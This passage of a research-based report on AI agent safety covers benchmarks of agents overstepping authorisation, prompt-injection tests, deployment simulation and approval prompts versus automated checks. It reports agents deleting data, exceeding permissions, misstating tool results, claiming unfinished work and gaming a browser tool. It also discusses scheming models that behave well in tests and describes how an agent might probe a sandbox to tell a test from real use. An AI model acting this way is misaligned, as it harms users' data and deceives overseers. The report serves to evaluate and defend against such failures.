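| Reasoning effort | Low: 19.3% | High: 19.1% |
| Source of pressure, in matched tasks | Malicious instructions: 17.6% | Ordinary circumstances: 23.5% |
| Effect of the forbidden action, in matched tasks | Direct harm: 17.9% | No direct harm: 20.8% |
| Contact with the user before finishing | Agent asked: 14.0% | Agent did not ask: 21.6% |

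More reasoning made almost no difference overall. It moved the rate by up to about six points in either direction for individual combinations of model and harness, but none of these changes was statistically significant. Ordinary pressures caused agents to overstep more often than planted instructions did, so a good result on a prompt injection test is weak evidence that an agent will avoid this kind of failure. The difference between harmful and harmless oversteps could be due to chance.

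Agents that asked the user overstepped less often, but this is only a correlation because the agents decided when to ask. Some tasks may have had an obvious point to check with the user and also been easier to complete without overstepping. In some runs, the model could have happened to be more cautious, making it both more likely to ask and less likely to overstep. After Zhang and colleagues adjusted for the model, harness, reasoning effort and field of work, the odds of overstepping were still 40% lower when the agent asked. That rules out some explanations, but not differences between individual tasks. To find out whether asking helps, researchers would have to require it in a random half of otherwise identical runs.

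Even then, the benefit might be smaller in real use. The simulated user in AuthorizationBench refused every forbidden action an agent proposed, whereas Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts.

The 19.2% overstepping rate that Zhang and colleagues report is best used to compare configurations. It doesn't support their claim that a user who delegates five tasks can expect an agent to overstep in one of them, because they built every task from a known failure and included something that might tempt the agent. The rate may also miss some overstepping, because they counted only the forbidden actions listed in advance and each run lasted at most five minutes.

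*ScopeBench* (Caldwell, Harley and colleagues, 2026) put agents under more pressure, with 30 hacking exercises in which the agent could reach its goal only by breaking the client's stated limits. In one, the agent had to read a restricted support ticket but could do so only by reassigning it, which the client had forbidden. Eight models in one harness stayed within the limits in 34.4% to 86.7% of runs. Claude Opus 4.8 did so in 70.0% of runs and the less capable Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 34.4%, so a more capable model is not necessarily more likely to overstep. Rewriting the limits as a formal list of rules made no clear difference overall.

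The violation rates in ScopeBench are higher than those in AuthorizationBench, where a legitimate route always existed, but the two also used different models and kinds of work. Caldwell and colleagues treat their rates as an upper bound for jobs that the agent can finish legitimately. They recorded only whether a run included a violation, not how serious it was, so evaluators would have to add that information to choose configurations by damage.

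### A direct test of permissive settings

In July 2026, Trajectory Labs, an outside testing company commissioned by Anthropic, compared permissive and protected settings. Anthropic published the results when it made auto mode the default in Claude Code. The testers ran 72 prompt-injection scenarios that Anthropic had not seen, ten times each. A successful attack would have done irreversible harm outside the test, such as leaking sensitive data or committing financial fraud.

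| Agent | Setting | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 | Auto mode | 0% |
| Claude Code with Anthropic's latest models | Bypass mode, no additional safeguards | 0.09% on average |
| Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol | Auto-review | 5.83% |
| Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol | Full Access | 19.03% |

Out of 720 attempted attacks on Codex in each setting, 42 succeeded with Auto-review and 137 with Full Access. Users who switched off the review therefore faced more than three times the risk from these attacks. If a quarter of Codex sessions used Full Access, a share taken from Claude Code, and the rest used Auto-review, 9.1% of these attacks would succeed, compared with 5.8% in a test of Auto-review alone.

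Results differed more between products than between settings. Claude Code in bypass mode resisted these attacks better than Codex with its reviewer on. A setting's name is therefore a poor guide to its failure rate, which is a reason to measure that rate directly.

The comparison between companies needs caution. Anthropic paid for the test and chose to publish it. Trajectory Labs developed the attacks against Claude Opus 4.7, an older Anthropic model, so they were new to all the tested models. But Anthropic may have had more chance to train its later models against Opus 4.7's weaknesses. Both products used a browser connection that Trajectory Labs built, which lacked the protections in OpenAI's and Anthropic's own browser extensions. Anthropic advises reading the results as a measure of the underlying models, not of complete products. OpenAI had also updated Auto-review by the time the results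 came out.

The test covered only prompt injection, so for the bookkeeper the 0.09% is reassuring about malicious emails but not about accidental deletions.

### Publishing the tested configuration as a limit

Engineers in other fields rarely call a machine safe without specifying where and how it will be used. McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025), in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, give the example of self-driving cars, which engineers assess for particular road layouts, speed limits and weather. These conditions form the car's "operational design domain". Researchers usually study the safety of large AI models apart from any particular use.

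Khlaaf proposes operational design domains for AI systems in general. General-purpose models have so many applications, each with its own risks, that Khlaaf considers it intractable to evaluate their safety without stated limits. The endless number of configurations is therefore a reason to state which ones a safety claim covers. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) offers wording for such claims. One example is that a system is safe when authorised employees use it with text from internal sources only. A stronger version adds that the system detects when it has left its tested limits and then stops, reduces what it does or hands over to a person.

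*Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents* (Tuan and Sanyal, 2026) applies the idea to companies' agents. Its "operational envelope" lists the actions an agent may take, the subjects it may deal with, the safety rules and regulations it must follow, and its level of autonomy. For example, an agent that checks for money laundering might be allowed to flag a suspicious transaction and file a report, but not to approve a loan. The four levels of autonomy run from making suggestions to acting alone, and each higher level requires more test scenarios and a higher pass mark. A certificate then ties the results to one version of the agent.

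Testing this close to the real setup can catch faults that a model developer would not look for. Tuan and Sanyal ran a screening agent at a Vietnamese bank in shadow mode, alongside the normal process. It missed two matches with a UN sanctions list because a misconfigured rule removed the accents from Vietnamese names. But their test scenarios, which a language model wrote from a structured description of the rules, covered only 48.3% of the regulatory requirements in their pilot, so a certificate based on such tests can suggest more thorough testing than was done.

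Some users also never learn of the stated limits. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack succeeded across 129 browser scenarios in Anthropic's tests. The article explains that this result holds only with auto mode on, but people who read only the headline will miss that condition. Other users ignore the limits, as the owners of exposed OpenClaw installations did. Developers can also use limits as an excuse for narrow testing. If a developer tests only the safest setting and declares all others out of scope, its safety claim may be accurate but not apply to a quarter of its users' sessions.

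A harness can enforce some limits, for example by refusing to start in bypass mode outside a container. The model's developer usually can't, because it doesn't control other companies' harnesses. A configuration can also change after the test. OpenClaw agents rewrite their own files, so an installation that matched its certificate in January may not match it in March.

Developers could make stated limits more useful by also testing agents just outside those limits and publishing the results. Anthropic did this when it reported attack rates for Fable 5.1 with and without its safeguards, and Trajectory Labs did it for bypass mode and Full Access. The most important untested setup to evaluate is probably the one from the severity example, in which an agent works without approval on a machine that holds a password to live data. A developer can recreate this setup in a sandbox with a fake database,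 record whether the agent uses the password, and run the same test on every new model.

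## Can developers predict real-world behaviour before release?

A developer that tests an agent on a fake database must first think of the danger the test is meant to catch. Developers can avoid some of this guesswork by giving a new model recorded requests that people made to earlier models, before the new model is released. OpenAI calls its version of this deployment simulation. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes the method and compares its forecasts for three models with what those models did after release.

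### How deployment simulation works

The method has five steps:

1. The developer picks user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model. It keeps each conversation up to that message and discards the rest.
2. The new model writes the next reply. It sees the same history as the old model did, including the old model's earlier replies.
3. An automated audit searches the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that the developer has not tracked before.
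4. For each known kind, another model acts as a grader and flags the replies that contain it. The share of flagged replies is the forecast.
5. After release, the developer runs the same graders on real conversations with the new model and compares the two rates.

Suppose a user asked GPT-5.2 three questions about a tax form. The developer might keep the conversation through the third question and have GPT-5.4 answer it. If a grader flags 20 of 100,000 such answers for misstating what a tool returned, the developer forecasts the same rate after release. The simulation stops after one reply, so it can't show how the user would have reacted. In preliminary experiments, simulating several turns did not noticeably improve the estimates.

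The fifth step lets developers find out whether their predictions were wrong. The forum version of *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* argues that safety evaluations should be "forecasts with post-release scorecards".

The main study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. All were with the "Thinking" versions of GPT-5, 5.1, 5.2 and 5.4, which reason before they answer. For GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues forecast the rates of 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Eleven were kinds of harmful content, such as hate speech. Most of the other nine were forms of dishonesty, such as claiming to have finished work that the model had not done.

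### How accurate the forecasts were

OpenAI's system cards already report results on difficult prompts, which are real conversations that earlier models handled badly. Nine of the content categories have such a test, so Williams and colleagues could compare these results with deployment simulation over three successive releases, for a total of 27 cases. In 13 cases, the real-world rate rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5. Deployment simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of them (92%) and the difficult prompts in 7 (54%). Three of the prompts' six misses concerned extremism, where every model passed every prompt and the tied scores predicted no direction. Thirteen cases is a small sample, and the simulation's lead shrinks when smaller changes are included. Across all 27 cases, the simulation was right in 20 and the prompts in 16.

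The simulation also predicts how often each behaviour will occur. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) gives a median error of a factor of 1.5, so for a true rate of 10 in 100,000 replies, a typical forecast would be 15 or 6.67. Some forecasts were much worse, as these examples for GPT-5.4 show (rates are per 100,000 replies).

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
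|---|---|---|---|
| Misstated or invented tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asked for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Claimed to have completed a task it had not | 256.0 | 281.2 | 259.1 |
| Produced hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Stated as fact what its own reasoning indicated was untrue | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Used the browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

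The simulation correctly predicted that false claims about tools would triple. The last behaviour, which OpenAI calls calculator hacking, increased by a similar factor, but the simulation underestimated its rate 21-fold. Assuming that GPT-5.4 would do this as often as GPT-5.2 would have been wrong by a factor of only about three.

The simulation predicted the new model's rate more closely than the previous model's rate did in 11 of the 20 categories, but it was no better overall on the measure that Williams and colleagues had chosen in advance. It was more accurate in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and in 3 of the 9 that changed less. Deployment simulation is therefore most useful for categories in which a new model behaves differently from the old one, though a developer can't be sure beforehand which those will be.

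The published GPT-5.4 forecasts were also made after the model's release. The team registered its first forecasts on 6 March 2026, before GPT-5.4 came out, then improved the simulation and registered new ones on 20 April, the day before anyone on the team looked at the real results. The new forecasts were still blind, but the first ones outperformed the difficult prompts by a smaller margin, which could easily have been chance.

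To find out why forecasts failed, Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.4 replay its own conversations, which ruled out changes in what users asked as a source of error. For the worst forecasts, the replay still did not reproduce the real rates, so most of the error came from differences between the simulated software and the real product. With a perfect copy of the product, the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold. The team suspects that it generated replies through a different system from the one ChatGPT uses, and has since fixed this. OpenAI controlled both systems and still got a 21-fold error, which suggests that forecasts for harnesses a developer has never run could also be far off.

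### Whether models notice the simulation

Models that recognise tests contribute to the evaluation gap, and replayed conversations should be harder to recognise because real people wrote the requests. Williams and colleagues tested this by having a separate copy of GPT-5.2 judge whether each transcript came from a test or from real use. It labelled 98.9% to 100% of the transcripts from each type of traditional evaluation as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones. The tests were often recognisable by their format, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called "solution.py". Many of the real conversations it mistook for tests came from users who were trying out the model or wanted help with schoolwork.

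The researchers also searched GPT-5.2's written reasoning for statements that it was being evaluated. These appeared in 1.2% of runs in one group of alignment tests, which look for deception and cheating, and 26.8% in another, compared with 0.018% of real conversations. The model reasoned about how someone might grade or monitor it in 62% to 76% of those test runs and 0.12% of real conversations. The rates in simulated conversations were within a factor of 2.6 of the real ones.

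This was easier than predicting behaviour before a release, because GPT-5.2 was continuing its own conversations. Before a release, the new model continues conversations that an older model started. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i et al., 2026) found that the older model leaves traces. Models rated how much agent transcripts from real use looked like tests, and 11.25% of the variation in ratings depended on which model had written the transcript. Regenerating up to nine of the last messages with another model did not remove the effect. The study measured what models can detect, so it remains unclear whether such traces change how a model behaves.

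Twelve models sorted 746 transcripts into tests and real use. They scored between 0.76 and 0.89, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The newest model from each of three companies scored highest in its family, so GPT-5.2's successors may recognise a replay as a test even when GPT-5.2 does not.

### Replaying an agent's work

Agents are harder to simulate than chatbots. One reply from a coding agent can involve hundreds of tool calls, and each result depends on files and services that have changed since the original session.

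Running an unreleased model on the live systems would be too risky, so OpenAI has another model write the tools' responses. Williams and colleagues tried this on about 120,000 Codex runs by OpenAI employees, drawn from sessions for which they had the complete state of the code. They gave the simulating model four aids:

- the original session, so that an identical tool call could get an identical result
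- a copy of the code as it stood at the time, in a container where the simulating model could run commands
- a database of tool calls and responses from other sessions
- read-only access to network services

A judge based on GPT-5.4 then compared a real and a simulated continuation of the same session and had to pick the real one. Without the aids, it picked the simulated version 11.6% of the time. With all four, it did so 49.5% of the time, almost exactly the 50% expected from guessing. When GPT-5.4 replayed its own sessions this way, it misbehaved at rates close to those in the real sessions.

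OpenAI used the same approach when it replayed employee tasks with GPT-6 Astra in the production version of the Codex harness. A monitor looked for actions that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without asking. It flagged Astra 34 times (0.063% of tasks) and the older GPT-5.6 Sol 73 times (0.135%). These rates are far below those in AuthorizationBench, where every task contained a temptation to overstep.

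Replaying work can also reveal failures that an evaluator might not think to test for, such as one agent misconfiguring another. In one task, an employee wanted an agent that would run every hour and fix failing code checks. Astra set it up with every available action enabled on its chat, source-control and task-management connections, and turned off approval for individual actions.

Astra seems to have been more suspicious of the simulation than GPT-5.2 was. Its reasoning showed awareness of a possible test in 9.6% of the replayed tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% in the original sessions. The original sessions came from several models, so part of the difference from them may be Astra's tendency to raise the subject. One participant in the forum post's discussion explains that tool errors and unexpectedly changed files can prompt such thoughts in real sessions too. When OpenAI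 excluded every task in which either model voiced suspicion, Astra still received about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol. The suspicion Astra wrote down therefore doesn't explain its better result, but Astra may also have had suspicions it didn't write down.

### What past traffic leaves out

The 1.3 million conversations in the main study included no ChatGPT Enterprise, API or Codex traffic. Williams and colleagues also left out temporary chats, conversations with attached files, and users who had not allowed OpenAI to use their data to improve models. The accuracy figures therefore apply to people chatting in ChatGPT and don't cover OpenClaw or most other independent harnesses, which reach OpenAI's models through the API. The Codex experiments did test an agent, but only OpenAI's own, used by OpenAI staff.

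A model developer receives the text of API requests and could in principle replay them with a new model. But the most realistic tool simulation relied on a full copy of the code each agent had worked on, and the developer has no copy of the mailbox or accounts folder that the bookkeeper's agent uses. If the new model opened an email that the old one had left unread, the simulator would have to invent the email's contents.

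A new harness has no past traffic to replay. Conversations from the summer of 2025 could not show how a model would handle OpenClaw's self-edited memory or its skills written by strangers, because OpenClaw did not exist yet. Past traffic is also limited when a model gains new kinds of access. If agents in the old sessions could read email but not send it, a faithful replay gives the new model no chance to send anything. The developer could add a sending tool, but the test would then depend on the developer's guess about how people would use it. Williams and colleagues warn that their results are not evidence of robustness to "step-changes in model affordances", meaning sudden additions to what a model can do.

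Rare failures are also hard to predict. OpenAI does not expect the method to measure behaviours that occur in fewer than one in 200,000 messages. The Astra replay was smaller, with 54,218 tasks. It produced no flags at the highest severity level, which covers actions that form part of a broader harmful plan. But that result is statistically compatible with a true rate of up to about one in 18,000 tasks, even if the monitor misses nothing.

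Williams and colleagues suggest replaying more of the risky conversations and correcting for this in the final estimate. The same method would suit sessions that are rare but potentially very damaging, such as those on machines that hold a live database password. If a developer could identify these sessions, it could draw half of its replays from them and then weight them by their true share of all sessions when calculating the overall rate.

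### The safe-to-dangerous shift

Even a very realistic replay differs from real use in that a safety test has to be safe. *The safe-to-dangerous shift is a fundamental problem*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues from this difference about models that might scheme, meaning behave well in tests in order to misbehave after release. Good test results are reassuring only if such a model can't tell tests from real use. Developers have to limit the harm an untrusted model can do during a test, but to be useful after release, the model needs some power to affect the world, and that power can also do harm. A capable enough schemer could therefore behave well until it finds signs that it has real power. It would need to recognise only a few real settings that offer a good opportunity to misbehave.

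The developer also can't easily measure whether the model can do this. The direct way would be to compare how it behaves in tests and in real use, but that requires releasing the model first.

Deployment simulation addresses part of this argument, because its requests and files come from real work and so lack the clues that let agents recognize traditional tests. But the simulation still has to limit harm, and an agent could detect that limit. For example, an agent with read-only network access could try to post a comment on a public website and check whether it appeared. OpenAI's realism tests would not show how well the simulation withstands such checks, because the judges read finished transcripts and could not try anything themselves.

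Simulation can estimate how often a model will make careless mistakes, because a careless model will probably be careless in a replay too. The agents that deleted PocketOS's database and the family photographs appear to have made mistakes of this kind, and nothing suggests that they were waiting until nobody was testing them. Simulation offers much less protection against a model that hides its intentions.

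Models can also mistake a real environment for a test. The UK AI Security Institute notes in the Astra system card that, in earlier security incidents, models from other developers wrongly described parts of a real environment as simulated before they overstepped their limits. A model that makes this mistake may take risks it would otherwise avoid.

*Bounding eval awareness of ~human-level AI across the safe-to-dangerous shift*, a follow-up to the essay, proposes having trusted experts, with help from AI, explore a mix of environments and try to tell the safe copies from those where their actions have real effects. If they fail, a model of roughly human ability would probably fail too. The follow-up acknowledges that this would be expensive and that a model might be better than a person at finding clues. A reader's harder objection is that a scheming model needs only one opportunity, so among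 perhaps a billion real sessions it could wait for one too complex for anyone to have faked. Developers can't run enough tests to rule that out.

### Public data for outside evaluators

The best data for deployment simulation is private, so outsiders can't easily repeat a developer's forecast. Williams and colleagues tried WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024 whose contributors got free access to ChatGPT and agreed to have their chats published. They replayed 100,000 of the conversations with each of three newer models. The resulting forecasts were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts based on OpenAI's recent private data. The WildChat forecasts also correctly predicted which of two models would do better 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

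Outside evaluators usually can't read a model's full reasoning. Without that reasoning, the average error in predicting dishonesty and similar misbehaviour rose from 2.5-fold to 3.1-fold, though the difference could be due to chance.

WildChat is a much poorer guide to how agents behave. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) list the six kinds of misbehaviour they consider most relevant to agents, such as lying about tools. Prediction errors for these six were about 37 times as large as for the rest. Around two-thirds of the WildChat conversations had at most two user messages, and 3% consisted of a single greeting.

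Companies can't share their users' conversations with one another, but public data allows comparisons between their models. Sheahan and Carroll gave 10,000 WildChat prompts to 15 models from four companies and had GPT-5.4 judge the replies. Eleven of the models also had published scores from Petri, Anthropic's tool for finding serious misalignment in invented conversations, and the two sets of results ranked those models in nearly the same order. Sheahan and Carroll acknowledge that GPT-5.4 may favour other OpenAI models. They got almost the same order with a second judge, but that was also an OpenAI model. They also suggest that the rankings may agree because both mostly reflect common faults, such as made-up facts, in which case neither is good evidence about rare and severe ones.

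Researchers have also begun to publish logs of real agent sessions. *SWE-chat* (2026) contains almost 18,000 coding sessions from developers who chose to record them, so it over-represents early adopters. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) uses 100 SWE-chat sessions as starting points to test whether agents overstep. It includes only Claude Code sessions so that every model is tested in the same harness. *AgentLogs* (2026) contains 635,886 sessions from public GitHub projects, but nearly all come from one agent, GitHub's Copilot.

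Outside evaluators can use these logs to replay programming work in a few popular harnesses, but none of the three collections covers a personal agent like the bookkeeper's. A public dataset of such sessions would need to include the owners' messages and accounts, or convincing substitutes for them.

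## Do approval prompts and safer defaults protect people?

Tests and replays won't reveal every failure before release, so users also need protection when an agent is about to act. Approval prompts and automated checks can stop a bad decision from taking effect. Isolation and narrow permissions limit the damage if nothing stops it.

### What each arrangement can stop

With approval prompts, the harness shows the user an action and waits for a yes or no. This helps when the user has information the agent lacks, such as who owns a folder, but only if the prompt makes the effect clear and the user reads it. With an automated check, a second model reviews actions in the user's place. It isn't subject to fatigue, but it has to infer what the user wants from what the user wrote. A sandbox, a read-only login or a token with narrow permissions restricts the agent regardless of what the user or second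 model approves, although the agent can still misuse any access its task requires.

| Mistake | Approval prompt | Automated check | Isolation and narrow permissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent finds a stray token and deletes a database with it | Stops it if the user recognises the target | Often stops it, because nobody authorised that token | Stop it if the token cannot delete storage |
| A program the user asked for also deletes data | Rarely stops it, because the prompt shows only the command | May miss it, because the user requested the command | Stop it if the program runs on a copy |
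| The agent tidies up a colleague's files along with the user's | Stops it if the user notices whose files they are | Often misses it unless the request mentions ownership | Stop it if the login covers only the user's files |
| The agent puts a private note in an email to a client | Stops it if the user reads the draft | May stop it | Do not stop it if the task needs both the notes and email |

Isolation is the most reliable way to stop several of these mistakes, but it takes the most work to set up. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes sandboxing as safe but high-maintenance, because each new capability needs configuring. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) adds that approving everything inside a sandbox is safe only if someone has configured the sandbox correctly.

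### What people catch when an agent asks

Anthropic compared approval prompts with its automated check, auto mode, before making auto mode the default. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not that the study was about their approvals. Anthropic reports that the testers refused the command in 143 cases (13.6%), while auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

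The testers caught only 6 of the 116 commands that auto mode missed. Together, the testers and auto mode would have stopped 89.6% of the commands, barely more than auto mode alone.

Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's block rate stayed flat. The decline fits approval fatigue, in which people stop reading prompts after seeing too many. But testers approved about 83% of the dangerous commands even early on, so fatigue explains only some of the approvals.

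Anthropic was testing its own product and published the results to justify a new default. The testers also weren't working on their own projects, so they had nothing to lose and may not have known which commands were normal. A programmer would probably react more often to a command aimed at their own database. But even if programmers caught four times as many dangerous commands on their own projects as the testers did, they would stop only 54%. The experiment is weaker evidence about careful reviewers, since few of the testers reviewed carefully. Anthropic concedes that auto mode is "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully reviews every action.

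People may do better with prompts they can understand. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, studied 113 people from outside the software industry. Each person supervised a simulated assistant through 18 actions, described in plain language. Seven of these actions, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages, went beyond the assigned task.

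Participants who had to approve every action stopped an average of 59.6% of the seven actions that exceeded the task. In a second group, a model let harmless actions through and passed the rest to the user. It passed on all seven unwanted actions, but participants stopped only 53.9% of them. A third group set rules in advance and stopped about 40%. They chose "ask me" for 114 of their 140 rules, then approved two-thirds of the unwanted actions that those rules sent back to them.

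These refusal rates are much higher than those in Anthropic's experiment, but the two studies are hard to compare. Yan's sessions lasted about 11 minutes and involved no real money, and some of the unwanted actions were fairly harmless, such as phoning the airport to confirm a flight.

In real use, many prompts are hard to judge. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that missing or inadequate user review contributed to 105. In 80 of those, the user had let the agent act without prompts, and in 31, the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the user's files. For example, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it lets the agent run whatever the script contains.

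### How an automated check decides

Claude Code's check lets the agent read files and make most edits inside the project folder without review, since a programmer can usually reverse such edits. Most other actions go to a classifier, which sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic withholds the agent's explanations, which might sway the classifier towards approval, and the tools' output, which might contain planted instructions. A quick first pass favours blocking, and a slower second pass rechecks whatever the first flagged.

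When the check blocks an action, the agent looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in one session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

In an early evaluation, the check blocked only 0.4% of harmless actions in 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic employees. It missed 17% of 52 dangerous actions that agents had attempted in real sessions. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be between about 10% and 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the action as dangerous but wrongly classified it as approved by the user. For instance, it treated one user's request to "clean up" a proposed code change as consent to overwrite the change's history.

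Apollo Research later inserted artificial attacks into recorded coding sessions. Anthropic strengthened the check in response, and the check's miss rate on Apollo's attacks fell from 12% to 7%. Apollo designed the attacks to find weaknesses, so neither figure is the miss rate in ordinary use.

Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, independently tested the permission checks in Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code, a similar harness. Their tasks included cancelling jobs and deleting old files. In one, a user asked an agent to delete outdated experiment files without specifying whose. The agent tried to delete a colleague's files, and the check approved the deletion.

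The agents proposed 143 actions that exceeded the benchmark's limits. In 132 of those cases, the limit appeared in neither the request nor the tools' output. Yang and colleagues then added a sentence stating the limits to each request and reran the checks on the same actions.

| Product | Excessive actions approved, original request | Excessive actions approved, limits stated | Permitted actions blocked, original request | Permitted actions blocked, limits stated |
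|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

With the original requests, the checks barely distinguished permitted actions from excessive ones. The Claude Code figures are uncertain because its agent proposed only 24 excessive actions. The check approved 13, 10 and 16 of those 24 on three occasions, so its decisions also vary by chance.

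Users often leave out rules they want followed, but it seems harsh to blame a check for not enforcing a rule that nobody stated. Stating the limits also helped the agents. When they repeated the full tasks with the limits in the request, they proposed no excessive actions in 384 runs. The bookkeeper could get some of this benefit by writing "remind only the customers on this list, and don't delete anything". These results are a best case, though, because Yang and colleagues took the wording from the benchmark's answers, while a user has to think of the limits in advance.

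A clear request doesn't protect users when a command has a hidden effect. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) describes two commands that users had requested and Claude Code's auto mode allowed. One was a deployment tool that also overwrote a source file, and the other updated a database and dropped three tables. The paper's remedy is to run a command in a sandbox first and show the reviewer what changed. The sandbox run revealed both problems, and the agent then found a safe way to finish each task. It added about half a second to each command that the reviewer allowed.

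Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI security, accepts that auto mode is better than constant approval prompts but wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's results. No injection succeeded against auto mode in the Trajectory Labs test, but Willison doubts any such check could stop a malicious software package whose instructions resemble normal setup steps. He would rather keep agents away from data and tools that could cause harm.

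### Harm in real sessions

Anthropic also compared manual approval with auto mode in real Claude Code sessions from May and June 2026. The sessions, which Anthropic's safety system had already flagged for review, came from accounts that had agreed to share data. A model graded how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, appeared in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. The rate was lower in auto mode at every severity level Anthropic tested.

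This comparison avoids the artificial setting of the tester experiment, but it doesn't show that auto mode caused the difference, because users chose their own mode. People working on live systems may have preferred manual approval because their work was dangerous. If so, their sessions would contain more serious harm regardless of which mode was safer.

The percentages are also shares of flagged sessions, not of all sessions, so they could differ even if both modes were equally safe. Suppose each mode had 100,000 sessions, 63 of which involved serious harm, and the safety system flagged all the harmful ones. If it flagged 1,000 manual sessions and 2,625 auto mode sessions in total, the shares would be 6.3% and 2.4%. The system might flag more auto mode sessions if, for example, it also flagged dangerous attempts that the check had blocked. Anthropic could have settled the question by giving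 randomly chosen users the new default first and comparing harm across all sessions in the two groups.

### Which defaults changed in 2026

Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* introduced the check as an optional preview. At the time, Claude Code asked by default before every file change and Bash command. On 14 August 2026, auto mode became the default for new sessions on Anthropic's individual and team plans. By November, it was the starting mode on every plan for interactive sessions in a terminal or the VS Code editor, according to Anthropic's *Permission modes*.

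The new default mainly affects people who never chose a mode. Those who had set a different mode keep it unless they accept an offer to switch, so some users will still start in bypass mode. Auto mode also ignores allow-rules broad enough to run any program, which restores some protection for the many users who had written such rules. When a script starts Claude Code and nobody has set a mode, the harness blocks any action that would need approval unless someone has allowed it in advance.

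Cursor has a similar check, Auto-review, which is now the default for new users. It can read a script before deciding whether the agent may run it. Gomes and McPeak, in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*, report that it blocks around 4% of the actions it reviews and that about 7% of chats are interrupted at least once. The check therefore rarely gets in the way, but these figures don't measure how many dangerous actions it misses.

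Codex's reviewer also leaves users with few decisions to make. Trębacz and colleagues report that after the seven denials in OpenAI's internal snapshot, the agent found a safer path in four cases and stopped to ask the user in the other three.

OpenClaw kept its permissive defaults, which let commands run on the owner's machine without a sandbox or an approval prompt. OpenClaw's *The trust boundary* describes this setup as being for "one trusted operator". That limits who may give the agent orders, but the agent can still misread them or follow instructions planted in an email. OpenClaw's *Permission modes* recommends an automated review mode for coding agents that need access to the owner's machine, but the owner has to switch it on.

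A safer default in Claude Code therefore does not protect someone who connects the same Claude model to OpenClaw. Even when OpenClaw runs Claude Code, OpenClaw's own policy determines which commands need approval, according to OpenClaw's *Exec approvals*. OpenAI runs persistent agents like OpenClaw internally with sandboxing, automatic review and separate agent identities. The bookkeeper is unlikely to have a security team to add these protections.

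### Should a person have to approve every action?

Anthropic opposes rules that would require a person to approve everything an agent does. Resilient Cyber's *The human in the loop illusion* quotes its argument that such rules "will create friction without necessarily producing safety benefits". Anthropic would instead focus on whether people can effectively monitor an agent and intervene. It has a commercial interest in this position, because agents that stop less often get more work done. But the tester experiment and Claude Code users' 97% approval rate both support the objection to blanket approval. If a rule produces hundreds of prompts, people may approve most of them without properly reviewing them.

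Monitoring can fail because some actions finish before anyone can intervene. PocketOS's database was deleted in nine seconds. When an action is both fast and irreversible, a person can prevent harm only by deciding beforehand whether to allow it, which is the best argument for mandatory approval. Only 0.8% of actions in Anthropic's API data appeared irreversible, so requiring approval just for such actions would produce few prompts.

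*A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a harness that blocks some actions outright, allows low-risk ones, and sends the rest to a person. It sorts actions by whether they can be undone and how much damage they could do. This is difficult because the same deletion may be harmless or disastrous, depending on whether a backup exists. If the categories are too coarse, the harness stops safe work, but somebody has to keep more detailed ones up to date.

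Showing fewer prompts wouldn't be enough, because the testers approved many dangerous commands early in their sessions. The prompts would also have to explain an action's consequences. Salerno and colleagues suggest showing whether the action can be undone. Asking users to approve a plan before the work starts may also hold their attention better, since Claude Code users reject 39% of plans. It would also let them state the missing limits that caused most of the errors in Yang and colleagues' tests. But a plan can't cover a step that the agent improvises later, as PocketOS's agent did.

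Software makers can avoid some of these decisions by making more actions reversible. Yan suggests a short countdown during which the user can cancel an action, or a way to undo it afterwards. Railway delays deletions of stored data by 48 hours, which protects customers whichever agent they use. A payment or an email to a client is harder to take back, so approval remains useful for those actions. Anthropic advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves, even in auto mode. For the bookkeeper, a sensible rule might require approval before each payment, with the recipient and amount clearly shown, but not before the agent files an invoice.

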